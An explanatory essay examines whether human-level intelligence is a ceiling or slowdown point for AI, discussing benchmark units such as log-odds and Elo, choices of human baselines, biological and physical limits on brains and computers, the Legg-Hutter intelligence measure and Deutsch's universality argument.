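# Is Human-Level Intelligence a Special Point, and Do AI Systems Slow Down When They Reach It?

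## The claims in dispute and how a slowdown would be measured

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long compared machines with humans. Programs have surpassed human performance in chess, Go and many written examinations, but people disagree about whether progress slows around the human level. Some think that level is an arbitrary point on a long scale, which machines pass without slowing down. Others think it is near a limit, or that progress becomes harder there. The answer affects how much time would pass between AI capable enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to be dangerous.

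Anon User, a commenter in the discussion *why do people think intelligence will be easy* on the web forum LessWrong, stated the first view bluntly, writing that on every measurable task where AI had surpassed people, it "blew past the human level of capability without slowing down". Anon User was replying to a participant who said that the human brain is a universal learner and that human intelligence is closer to the peak of what is physically possible than to an ant's.

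Anon User's claim covers only tasks on which AI has already surpassed people. It excludes tasks on which programs stalled just short of human performance, so it could be true even if human level were a hard limit on many tasks.

The exchange also runs together three questions:

- Is human level a ceiling, that is, a level that performance cannot exceed?
- Does the rate of improvement fall near or above human level? Such a fall is a slowdown.
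- How long does AI take to cross the human range, the span from a beginner or weak performer to the best human? This is the crossing time.

Whether there is a ceiling at human level, how long programs take to cross the human range, and whether they slow down are separate questions. Noughts and crosses has a ceiling at human level, because an attentive adult never loses and no machine can improve on that. Suppose instead that on some open-ended scale a beginner scores 1,000, the world champion scores 3,000, and programs gain 50 points every year. They take forty years to cross the human range, but they never slow down. Now suppose that programs go from 1,000 to 3,000 in two years and gain 50 points a year from then on. They cross the human range quickly and slow down sharply at the top, but there is still no ceiling.

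Much of the writing on the subject answers only one of the three questions. *Superintelligence FAQ* makes a claim about crossing time. It takes the history of computer Go, adds fifty years to each date, and arrives at AI that is less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where AI passes expert level, it does so quickly and does not fall back, but this leaves open how fast it improves afterwards. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of abstract reasoning, makes a claim about a ceiling. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes him as calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and takes him to mean that people already turn experience into general knowledge about as efficiently as anything could. Chollet treats speed and memory separately, so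 a machine could meet his bound and still outdo people where those matter.

### Whose level counts as human level

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers, Ng (2018) imagines a system that diagnoses patients from X-ray images. A person with no medical background beyond some basic training gets 15% of the images wrong. A junior doctor gets 10% wrong, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors who debate each image 2%. Any of these four error rates could serve as "human-level performance".

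Ng chooses 2% because he wants to estimate the lowest error rate that any system could reach. Since the team reaches 2%, that rate cannot be higher than 2%. A hospital that is short of junior doctors might reasonably care more about 10%. The choice changes the date at which a program "reaches human level". If the program's error rate halved every two years, it would need almost six years to get from the lay person's 15% to the team's 2%. During that time, two observers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the program had reached human level.

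Current practice varies at least as much as in Ng's example. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the problems. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same time limit and computing budget. The best attempt became the expert baseline, which rises with the number of people who try. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the machine. A system could perform far better than that sample and still be far below the researchers.

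In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single baseline with a scale that covers everyone. They grade a test question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. In the simplest version, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. Anyone who claims that a system is "above human level" then has to give a number. The scale's weak point is its link to the world's population, because the available test results come from particular groups, often schoolchildren, and Romero and colleagues use a large language model to extrapolate from them to the whole population.

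A more modest remedy is to report who the human participants were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part and what their qualifications were. Small samples give noisy baselines, and readers cannot interpret a comparison with "experts" without knowing what kind of experts they were.

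Comparisons with human performance can also mislead when people supply the correct answers. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, a later letter, Ng considers workers who look at pictures of phones and mark them as scratched or not. If a second worker disagrees with the first on one phone in ten, human performance comes out at 90%. That figure measures how often the two workers agree on what counts as a scratch. A clearer rule about how long a scratch must be would raise it, even if the workers got no better at seeing scratches. A program that scored 91% under the old rule would have beaten people only at predicting the first worker's labels.

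### How the unit can create or hide a slowdown

The most common measure of progress is percentage accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 10% to 5% in one year and from 5% to 2.5% in the next. The system halves its errors each year, but its accuracy rises by 5 percentage points and then by 2.5, so a graph of accuracy shows the yearly gain falling by half.

Statisticians avoid this compression by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. For a probability of success *p*:

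$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The scale is zero at 50% and has no top. On it, the two years look nearly alike:

| Error rate | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Odds of success | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | – | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | – |
| 5% | 95% | 5 points | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 0.75 |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 39 to 1 | 3.66 | 0.72 |

Games have a scale of the same kind. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number, and the gap between two players' numbers implies an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts* (2023) states the usual formula. For players A and B with ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected score of A is:

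$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

To see the link with log-odds, divide A's expected score by B's, which is 1 − *E*<sub>A</sub>. The result is 10 to the power (*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400. Taking logarithms then gives:

$$R_A - R_B = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\ln\left(\frac{E_A}{1-E_A}\right) \approx 174 \times \text{log-odds}(E_A)$$

An Elo gap is therefore about 174 times the log-odds of the expected score. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI models by playing the things they build against one another, uses the same conversion, in which a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. The two gains in the table would come to about 130 and 125 Elo points. The remaining difference is that an exam compares a system with a fixed answer key, while an Elo rating compares a player with the other players in the pool and has no natural zero.

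In a 2017 review of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, Sarah Constantin wrote that progress in image recognition seemed to flatten as programs approached and passed human accuracy. Her evidence included ImageNet, a competition in classifying photographs. She later added a note withdrawing the claim, pointing out that raw scores have to improve by smaller steps as they near 100%. When she used the negative logarithm of the error rate instead, progress on ImageNet from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear, with a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. This measure is close to log-odds when errors are rare, and it rises by the same amount each time the error rate halves.

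Similar readings still appear. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues for diminishing returns partly from the yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the leading models were already scoring around 90% by late 2024, so another 16-point gain was impossible. The slowdown is smaller when measured in log-odds. Using illustrative starting scores of 50% and 90%, a rise from 50% to 66.1% is a gain of 0.67, and a rise from 90% to 93.6% is a gain of 0.49. The drop is then about a quarter instead of more than three-quarters. The remaining slowdown would still need an explanation.

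Other units make late progress look faster still. In the LessWrong discussion, the person who asked the question gave the series 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 93.75% as an example of diminishing returns, since each improvement halves the error but adds less accuracy than the one before. A respondent instead considered chains of reasoning in which every step has to be right. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of ten steps is correct about 90% of the time. Raising accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, gives the same success rate for a chain of 105 steps, about ten times as long.

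In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) show that the same progress can look slow or fast depending on how it is measured. They tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work task and asked experienced workers whether a manager would accept the results without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of the leading models rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Progress is slow when measured by the failure rate, which halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, but very fast when measured by the length of task that models complete at a given success rate, which doubles every 2.7 months.

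Both figures are right. In these data, a task ten times as long has log-odds of success only 0.27 lower, so doubling a task's length lowers them by about 0.08. Going from 60% to 70% in five quarters raises the log-odds by roughly 0.35 a year, enough to offset more than four doublings of task length. Long tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than short ones, so a small improvement greatly increased the length of task they could handle at a given success rate. With such data, whether progress sounds slow or fast depends on the unit used to report it.

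Even a curve in log-odds flattens as scores approach a limit set by the test. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that is right about every question scores 97%, and its log-odds stop at about 3.5. This is an example of irreducible error, the error that remains for even the best possible predictor because the answer is partly random or information is missing.

### What a fair test needs

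Testing whether AI slows at human level requires measuring performance on one task, in one unit, from well below the level of a stated group of people to well above it. This is difficult because evaluators tend to abandon a test soon after machines do well on it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that evaluators turned to harder tests once the leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. The record on the old test then ends just where it would become informative, and joining it to a new test changes both the questions and the human baseline. Ng's claim that progress is usually slower once machines surpass people compares the pace before and after that point, so it can't be tested with a record that stops there.

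Measuring a slowdown also requires an account of the money, computing power and research effort that went in. Suppose that a program gains 0.7 in log-odds every year, before and after it passes the best human, but that its developers doubled their computing power each year before the crossing and quadrupled it each year afterwards. The curve over time is straight, but the gain per doubling of computing power has fallen from 0.7 to 0.35. Progress became harder, and the faster growth in computing power made up for it. A rating can also level off because effort fell, since a company that has beaten the world champion may move its staff to another problem.

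El Louadi is therefore right to compare gains with spending, which by his figures grew from 52 billion dollars a year to a projected 250 billion over the period. But his comparison does not isolate the effect of reaching human level. The spending covers research and development in general, most of which had purposes other than a multiple-choice exam. Diminishing returns are also not enough to show that human level is a special point, since returns would have to fall faster near it than they were already falling below it.

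Progress can also slow because inputs run short, and this could happen just as AI reaches human level. In one scenario for 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), progress slows partly because existing methods struggle with their known limitations and partly because investors see lower returns and AI systems grow more slowly. In the conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI reaches parity with people just as limits on electrical power stop training runs from growing. A graph of capability against time could then bend at exactly human level because of the limited electricity supply.

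## Arguments from biology, evolution and physics

The best-known argument that human ability is an arbitrary point is based on the constraints on the brain's evolution. If skull size, the difficulty of birth and food supply set the level of human intelligence, there is no obvious reason for a machine free of all three to stop at that level.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and writes that they fill this niche because they got there first. Suppose a lineage becomes more intelligent over hundreds of thousands of years, but once past some threshold its members can accumulate tools, writing and science in only thousands. Civilisation then appears when the species has barely crossed the threshold, before natural selection can make it much more intelligent.

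The timing fits this argument only loosely. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old and farming is about 12,000 years old, so people lived for a very long time without starting a civilisation. Population, climate and inherited knowledge may have had more effect on when civilisation began than any threshold in the brain. The argument also concerns only the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. Humans could be barely above that minimum and still be close to the maximum, if the two are close together.

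Bostrom has separate reasons for thinking that the maximum is far off. One of his reasons is that human biology could support more intelligence than people now have. Each person carries perhaps hundreds of slightly harmful mutations, which he suggests may explain much of the variation in intelligence. He estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos would add at most 11.5 IQ points, and that repeating this for ten generations would add less than 130. But IQ only measures people relative to one another, and there is nobody to compare with at 130 points above average, which is almost nine standard deviations, so it is unclear what a person with that score could do.

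He also points to people with narrow deficits, such as those who cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. Some human talents evidently depend on specialised circuits, so there may be other circuits, and other talents, that no human has. This argument makes such talents plausible, but does not show how many there are or how hard they would be to build.

### Food, heat and birth

The brain runs on 15 to 20 watts. It makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of their daily energy, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Working group asks, what's the benefit of a brain?* (2026). David Wolpert, a professor there, calls this "an off-the-charts fitness cost" and says researchers had not rigorously examined how the benefits of intelligence offset it.

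Birth is the other familiar constraint. A baby with a bigger head needs a wider birth canal, but a wider pelvis has disadvantages, a conflict anthropologists call the obstetrical dilemma. In the classic version, a wide pelvis makes walking less efficient. Several anthropologists reject this version, partly because small studies found no clear link between hip width and the energy used in walking. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, reanalysed one such dataset and found a weak but significant link. They add that a more spacious canal raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders, so selection would act against it even if it had no effect on walking efficiency.

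The dilemma may be real without limiting adult intelligence. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) found that humans have the tightest fit of any living ape, but that squirrel monkeys and bushbabies have a tighter one. Human brains also grow mostly after birth. *Take it to the limit* reports that a human newborn's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates.

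In *Evolution of the human brain*, a review of how primate brains change with size, Hofman (2014) doubts that birth sets the limit on brain size. He also cites an analysis in which heat and energy supply would not constrain the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. This is compatible with Wolpert's remark, which concerns whether a larger brain would increase the number of surviving offspring enough to justify the extra food. Further growth could fail that test even if the brain were far below its physiological limit.

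### The cost of wiring

Hofman thinks that the binding constraint is wiring. If every unit in a network connects to every other, the number of connections *C* grows almost as the square of the number of units *U*:

$$C = U(U-1)$$

Linking every unit directly to every other takes 90 one-way connections for ten units and 380 for twenty. Brains need far fewer because each neuron connects to only a small share of the others, but wiring still takes up a growing share of the space as brains get larger. Across monkeys, apes and humans, Hofman finds that the volume of grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and local connections, grows as brain volume to the power 0.985. The volume of white matter, which consists of long-distance fibres, grows as brain volume to the power 1.241. A brain of twice the volume therefore has about twice the grey matter but 2.4 times the white matter. White matter takes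 up 9% of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and about 35% in a human, and it would take up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain.

Neurons have little room for improvement. *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by the journalist Douglas Fox, describes the trade-offs. Doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signal, doubles its energy use but speeds up the signal by only about 40%. Thinner axons would save space, but they are noisy. The signal depends on ion channels, protein valves that sometimes open at random, and a thin axon has too few of them for the errors to average out. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of 150 to 200 nanometres, and the thinnest axons in the cortex are already close to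 that.

Hofman collects several estimates of where a brain of the present design would start to have problems. The table's last column assumes a human brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres.

| What reaches its limit | Brain volume | Multiple of the human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Area through which fibres enter and leave the folds of the cortex | 2,800 cm³ | 2 |
| Information processed per unit of time | About twice the present volume | About 2 |
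| Volume of the structures outside the cortex | About 3,500 cm³ | 2.5 |
| Space for anything other than cortex | About 8,750 cm³ | 6 |
| Heat removal and energy supply | At least ten times the present volume | 10 or more |

Hofman concludes that "we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", but his own figures put the limit further away. He puts modern humans at about two-thirds of the maximum, and in the model of information processing they are 20–30% below the optimum. A larger brain of the same design could therefore process roughly 25–50% more than ours, though nobody knows how much more intelligent that would make a person. The two-thirds figure is also indirect, because it measures the volume of the structures outside the cortex, which Hofman uses as a stand-in for processing power. He reached it by extending a trend well beyond the largest existing primate brain.

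More importantly, all these estimates except the last assume that the brain's design stays the same. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, but in primates they hardly change. As a result, humans fit 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, whereas Scientific American reports that a rodent with as many would need a 45-kilogram brain. A biologist who knew only rodents and assumed a constant design would have put the limit of intelligence far below the human level. Birds are another reason to doubt this assumption, since their brains are much smaller and lighter than mammal brains and organised differently, yet *Biology, geometry and information* says they are capable of comparable intelligence.

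Some evidence supports the other side. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told the magazine that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision, smell and navigation, although their brains look nothing alike. Separate lineages may arrive at the same solution because there is little left to improve. But that would be a limit on what neurons can do, and concluding that it also applies to computers is a much bigger step.

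Computers have no ion channels, but they have their own noise problem. The same article predicted that transistors about 10 nanometres across would be unpredictable, because a single boron atom could change their behaviour. Engineers can switch to another kind of component, whereas evolution had to keep working with neurons.

A limit on energy efficiency would apply to computers more directly, because it comes from physics. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that the brain's signalling uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy that physics allows, given the layout of its wiring. The essay argues that if brains were a million times less efficient than physics allows, computer chips could improve a millionfold after matching them, but that this easy source of progress is missing if brains are already near the limit.

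A reader replied in the comments that energy is not holding AI back, and a simple calculation supports this. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains, so a machine no more efficient than a brain could be far larger than one. If brains are near the limit of energy efficiency, thinking beyond human level would take a lot of energy and progress towards it might slow, but this would not cap intelligence at human level.

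### Diminishing returns in evolution

Some people who place humans near a limit argue that evolution had already reached diminishing returns on cognition. Greater cognitive ability does have drawbacks. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, a review of research on non-human animals, notes that neural tissue takes up space and energy, that a gain in one mental ability can mean a loss in another, and that learning faster or remembering more is not always an advantage. *Genomic trade-offs* discusses the hypothesis that the gene variants behind human cognition also cause cognitive disorders. The analogy is with sickle cell disease, where one copy of the variant protects against malaria but two copies cause the disease.

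Laughlin also expects diminishing returns in brains and doubts there is a hard limit. "It becomes less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it," he told Scientific American.

Natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring. Suppose a slightly larger brain would let an animal solve 20% more problems, but would require 5% more food, and the extra solutions would bring in only 4% more. Selection would then work against the larger brain, even though ability was still rising steeply. A company that sells solutions would face quite different costs and prices. Diminishing returns in evolution would carry over to machines only if thinking itself had become less useful, but an animal's fitness depends on both how useful thinking is and how much food it requires.

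Human evolution does not suggest that larger brains brought poor returns for long. Hofman reports that brain volume has tripled in about 2.5 million years, and the benefits of larger brains must have made up for the drawbacks during that time. Better cognition may not always need a bigger brain. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that animals can reach more sophisticated solutions by putting existing brain areas to new uses, without using more energy.

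### What digital systems gain from more computing power

Bostrom compares the speed and possible size of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Signals travel along axons at 120 metres a second or less, but optical signals between processors can travel at the speed of light. If a signal has to cross the whole system and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be no larger than 0.11 cubic metres, roughly the volume of eighty human brains, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet.

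He also cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, less than a cheap phone can hold. Hofman estimates the brain's capacity at 1.25 trillion bytes, ten thousand times as much, but even that would fit on an ordinary disk drive.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, list advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve:

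- They take in information and produce output faster. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- They think faster, because developers can speed up each step or run many lines of reasoning at once.
- They can hold far more in working memory, and they already memorise large parts of the internet. People can keep only four or five items in mind at a time, by Bostrom's figure.
- They can move to a more powerful or more efficient computer.
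- Operators can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause them, back them up and restore them.
- Copies can share their experience. Identical copies can even pool the raw adjustments that learning makes to them.

The report also mentions drawbacks. Analogue computation, which uses continuous physical quantities, could in principle need less energy than digital computation. Watching a recording of someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them, which limits what systems can learn from shared experience. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit may never need such models, and so may never develop them.

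Nearly everything on the list concerns speed, memory or numbers, and none of it guarantees better ideas. According to the report itself, just adding computing power to a brute-force search fails on all but toy problems, and even in chess the large gains came from searching more cleverly.

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think it unlikely that AI, or at least groups and organisations made up of AI systems, will level off around the human level. They use "human level" to mean roughly the median person, a lower bar than the best expert. The qualification about collectives matters even more, because a single system could level off at human ability while a million copies of it, working together, did more than any person or company.

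How much copies add depends on the task. Bostrom observes that groups do well on problems they can split into parts and check separately, and badly where the work has to come from one mind. For example, an office full of hack writers would not have produced *In Search of Lost Time*. Exact copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 systems each answered yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. If they all erred on the same questions, the vote would be right only 60% of the time. So the judgement is most secure for work that divides easily, and it leaves open whether one system can think better than the best person.

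According to the report, the supply of effective compute, rather than a plateau at human level, may determine how far AI gets. Effective compute is a measure that counts more efficient algorithms as extra hardware. The report estimates that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows about tenfold. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute, ability rises at a steady pace while that growth lasts and slows when the growth slows. This could happen around human level, but only by chance.

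### Limits that bind any system

Physics limits every computer, whatever it is made of. No signal can travel faster than light. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation for a given mass, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of a given size and energy can contain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature:

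$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2$$

At body temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so 20 watts is enough for nearly 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. These limits do rule out endless exponential growth. Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* points out that even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as the cube of time.

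They give much less information about where humans stand. The essay *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (2024) cites estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> operations a second, and a physical limit of about 10<sup>48</sup> a second for each kilogram of computer. It concludes that there is plenty of room for improvement. Even the highest brain estimate is far below that limit, but the estimates differ by a factor of 10<sup>16</sup>. The highest cannot describe what the brain does in any ordinary sense. If each operation erased a single bit, 10<sup>28</sup> operations a second would need 30 megawatts, far more than a brain uses. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of the computation needed to imitate a brain in fine detail on a digital computer. Even with an exact count, we would not know how much ability a thousand times as many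 operations would add.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), says that the laws of physics allow minds that think many thousands of times faster than people and copy themselves. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that anyone can work out how to build them. For example, biologists had mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by the mid-1980s, but when Bostrom wrote almost thirty years later, nobody had managed to emulate its brain on a computer.

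Human brains are proof that matter can produce human intelligence, and no such example exists for general intelligence beyond it. However, anyone who could run a faithful emulation of a human brain could presumably run it faster on a faster computer, and could also copy it. Superhuman speed and numbers would then need no new discovery about intelligence, although superhuman quality of thought still might.

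Mathematical limits apply to both people and machines. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and no person is known to have a general method either. Other problems can be solved in principle, but finding the solution takes too long. Suppose the work doubles with each item added to a problem. A machine a million times faster than a person could handle only about twenty more items in the same time. Progress on such a problem would look slow, but no slower above human level than below it. Genewein and colleagues add that these limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often work well in practice with far less computation.

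Some limits lie close to human performance, but only on particular tasks. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever the people or machines running it, unless someone can simulate the patients accurately enough. Forecasts depend on inexact measurements. If small errors in a weather forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days. The best human teams may already be near the limit on a task like this, but finding out requires studying the task itself.

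## Formal measures of intelligence and the claim that human minds are universal

Physicists state their limits in operations, bits and joules. Measuring how close people are to the greatest possible intelligence also requires a scale of intelligence, preferably one not based on human abilities. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes such a scale. The physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind can be qualitatively superior to the human mind, however much faster it is. Other writers doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

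### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess.

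The score of an agent *π* is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- *μ* is one environment, including its rewards, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. They may involve chance, but the total reward in each can never exceed 1.
- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
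- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is best. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. Because the weights are unequal, the measure also avoids the "no free lunch" theorem,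 under which no learner beats any other when all problems count equally.

On this scale, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the simple program learns something in many environments and Deep Blue can only play chess. But the scale also gives almost no weight to tasks that people care about. If chess takes 1,000 bits to describe and the simplest environments take 10, chess counts about 10<sup>−298</sup> times as much as one of those environments, and the difference between a beginner and the world champion barely changes the score.

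AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, gets the highest possible score. At every step, it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, and even with those values the planning would take impossibly long. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains.

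Nothing in the formula marks the human level. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom of the scale and AIXI scores at the top, but Legg and Hutter do not know where people would fall. They observe that much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. The score is not computable, so a practical test is not straightforward to build, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

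Human results do exist for a related test, the C-Test, in which people continue sequences such as "a, d, g, j". The questions are rated for difficulty using a computable version of complexity. But the C-Test covers only prediction, whereas the full measure also covers acting and exploring.

Legg and Hutter set out to design a scale that did not refer to people, so its lack of a human mark is weak support for the view that human level is an arbitrary point, although it is sometimes cited for that view. Their formula implies that people score below AIXI, but not by how much. It also doesn't show how hard it is to get from one score to the next, which we would need to know to predict a slowdown.

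### The choice of weights

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine. For many purposes this hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant. But an environment's weight falls exponentially as its complexity rises. With an interpreter of only 100 bits, changing the machine can multiply or divide that weight by as much as 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

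Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weights can distort an agent's score. They imagine an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none, and they give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, regardless of what else they can do.

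Leike and Hutter also give more general results. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. AIXI built around one machine can score close to the minimum when the examiner uses another. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. If a program could reproduce a person's behaviour, some choice of machine would place that person near the top of the scale. The measure cannot establish how close humans are to the maximum until someone justifies a particular choice of machine.

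*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but it objects to an earlier step in the argument, the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights given to those environments.

It is also unclear whether all computable tasks are the right ones to measure. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AIXI would be a dangerous driver because it would have to learn about roads by trial and error, whereas Google's self-driving system starts with a good deal of knowledge about them. Genewein and colleagues answer that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data, and that AIXI is bound to do better than such a system as the range of tasks widens. They also consider limiting the measure to tasks of present or future human interest, but many of AIXI's guarantees would then be lost.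 This limit would also make the definition depend on people again. A list of tasks that interest people is likely to favour what people do well, so a high human score would be partly a result of how the tasks were chosen.

### Deutsch's argument for universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that human minds have unlimited reach. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, reproduces the main passages. Deutsch is replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The argument also appears in an essay by Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. Its steps are roughly these:

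1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. The hardware of one mind can therefore surpass that of another only in speed and memory, and technology can equalise both.
4. Minds reach new understanding by guessing explanations and correcting them. People can do this, and whatever has an explanation at all is within reach of the process.
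5. So no mind, biological or artificial, can be to people as people are to insects.

If the argument is right, human level is a threshold. Deutsch expects AI to arrive in a "jump to universality", after which there is no higher kind of intelligence to reach. But the argument is about what a mind can eventually understand, so it does not limit how fast or how well a machine performs.

Deutsch accepts this, telling Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files II* that aliens might have computers that are faster and have more memory, "but that's it". Speed and memory, however, greatly affect what a computer can do in practice. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares the argument to treating all general-purpose computers as equally capable, even though their memory and speed are finite and vary widely. For example, a person could in principle play superhuman chess by working through a chess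 program with pencil and paper. If the program needs ten billion operations per move and the person does one a second, each move takes more than 300 years.

Deutsch's account of prehistory also separates universality from performance. He thinks early humans already had the capacity to create explanations, but that their cultures suppressed it so thoroughly that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. On his account, equally universal minds can perform as differently as those in a culture that invents nothing and those in one that invents computers.

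### Tools and time

The defence is that people can make up any difference in speed or memory. They have extended their thinking with writing for thousands of years, and Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If someone builds a faster thinking machine, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

This works best for problems that aren't urgent. A mathematician with enough paper and patience can follow a very long proof, but an answer that comes years later is no use in a contest or during surgery. Deutsch himself mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some cases are too large to solve within the age of the universe.

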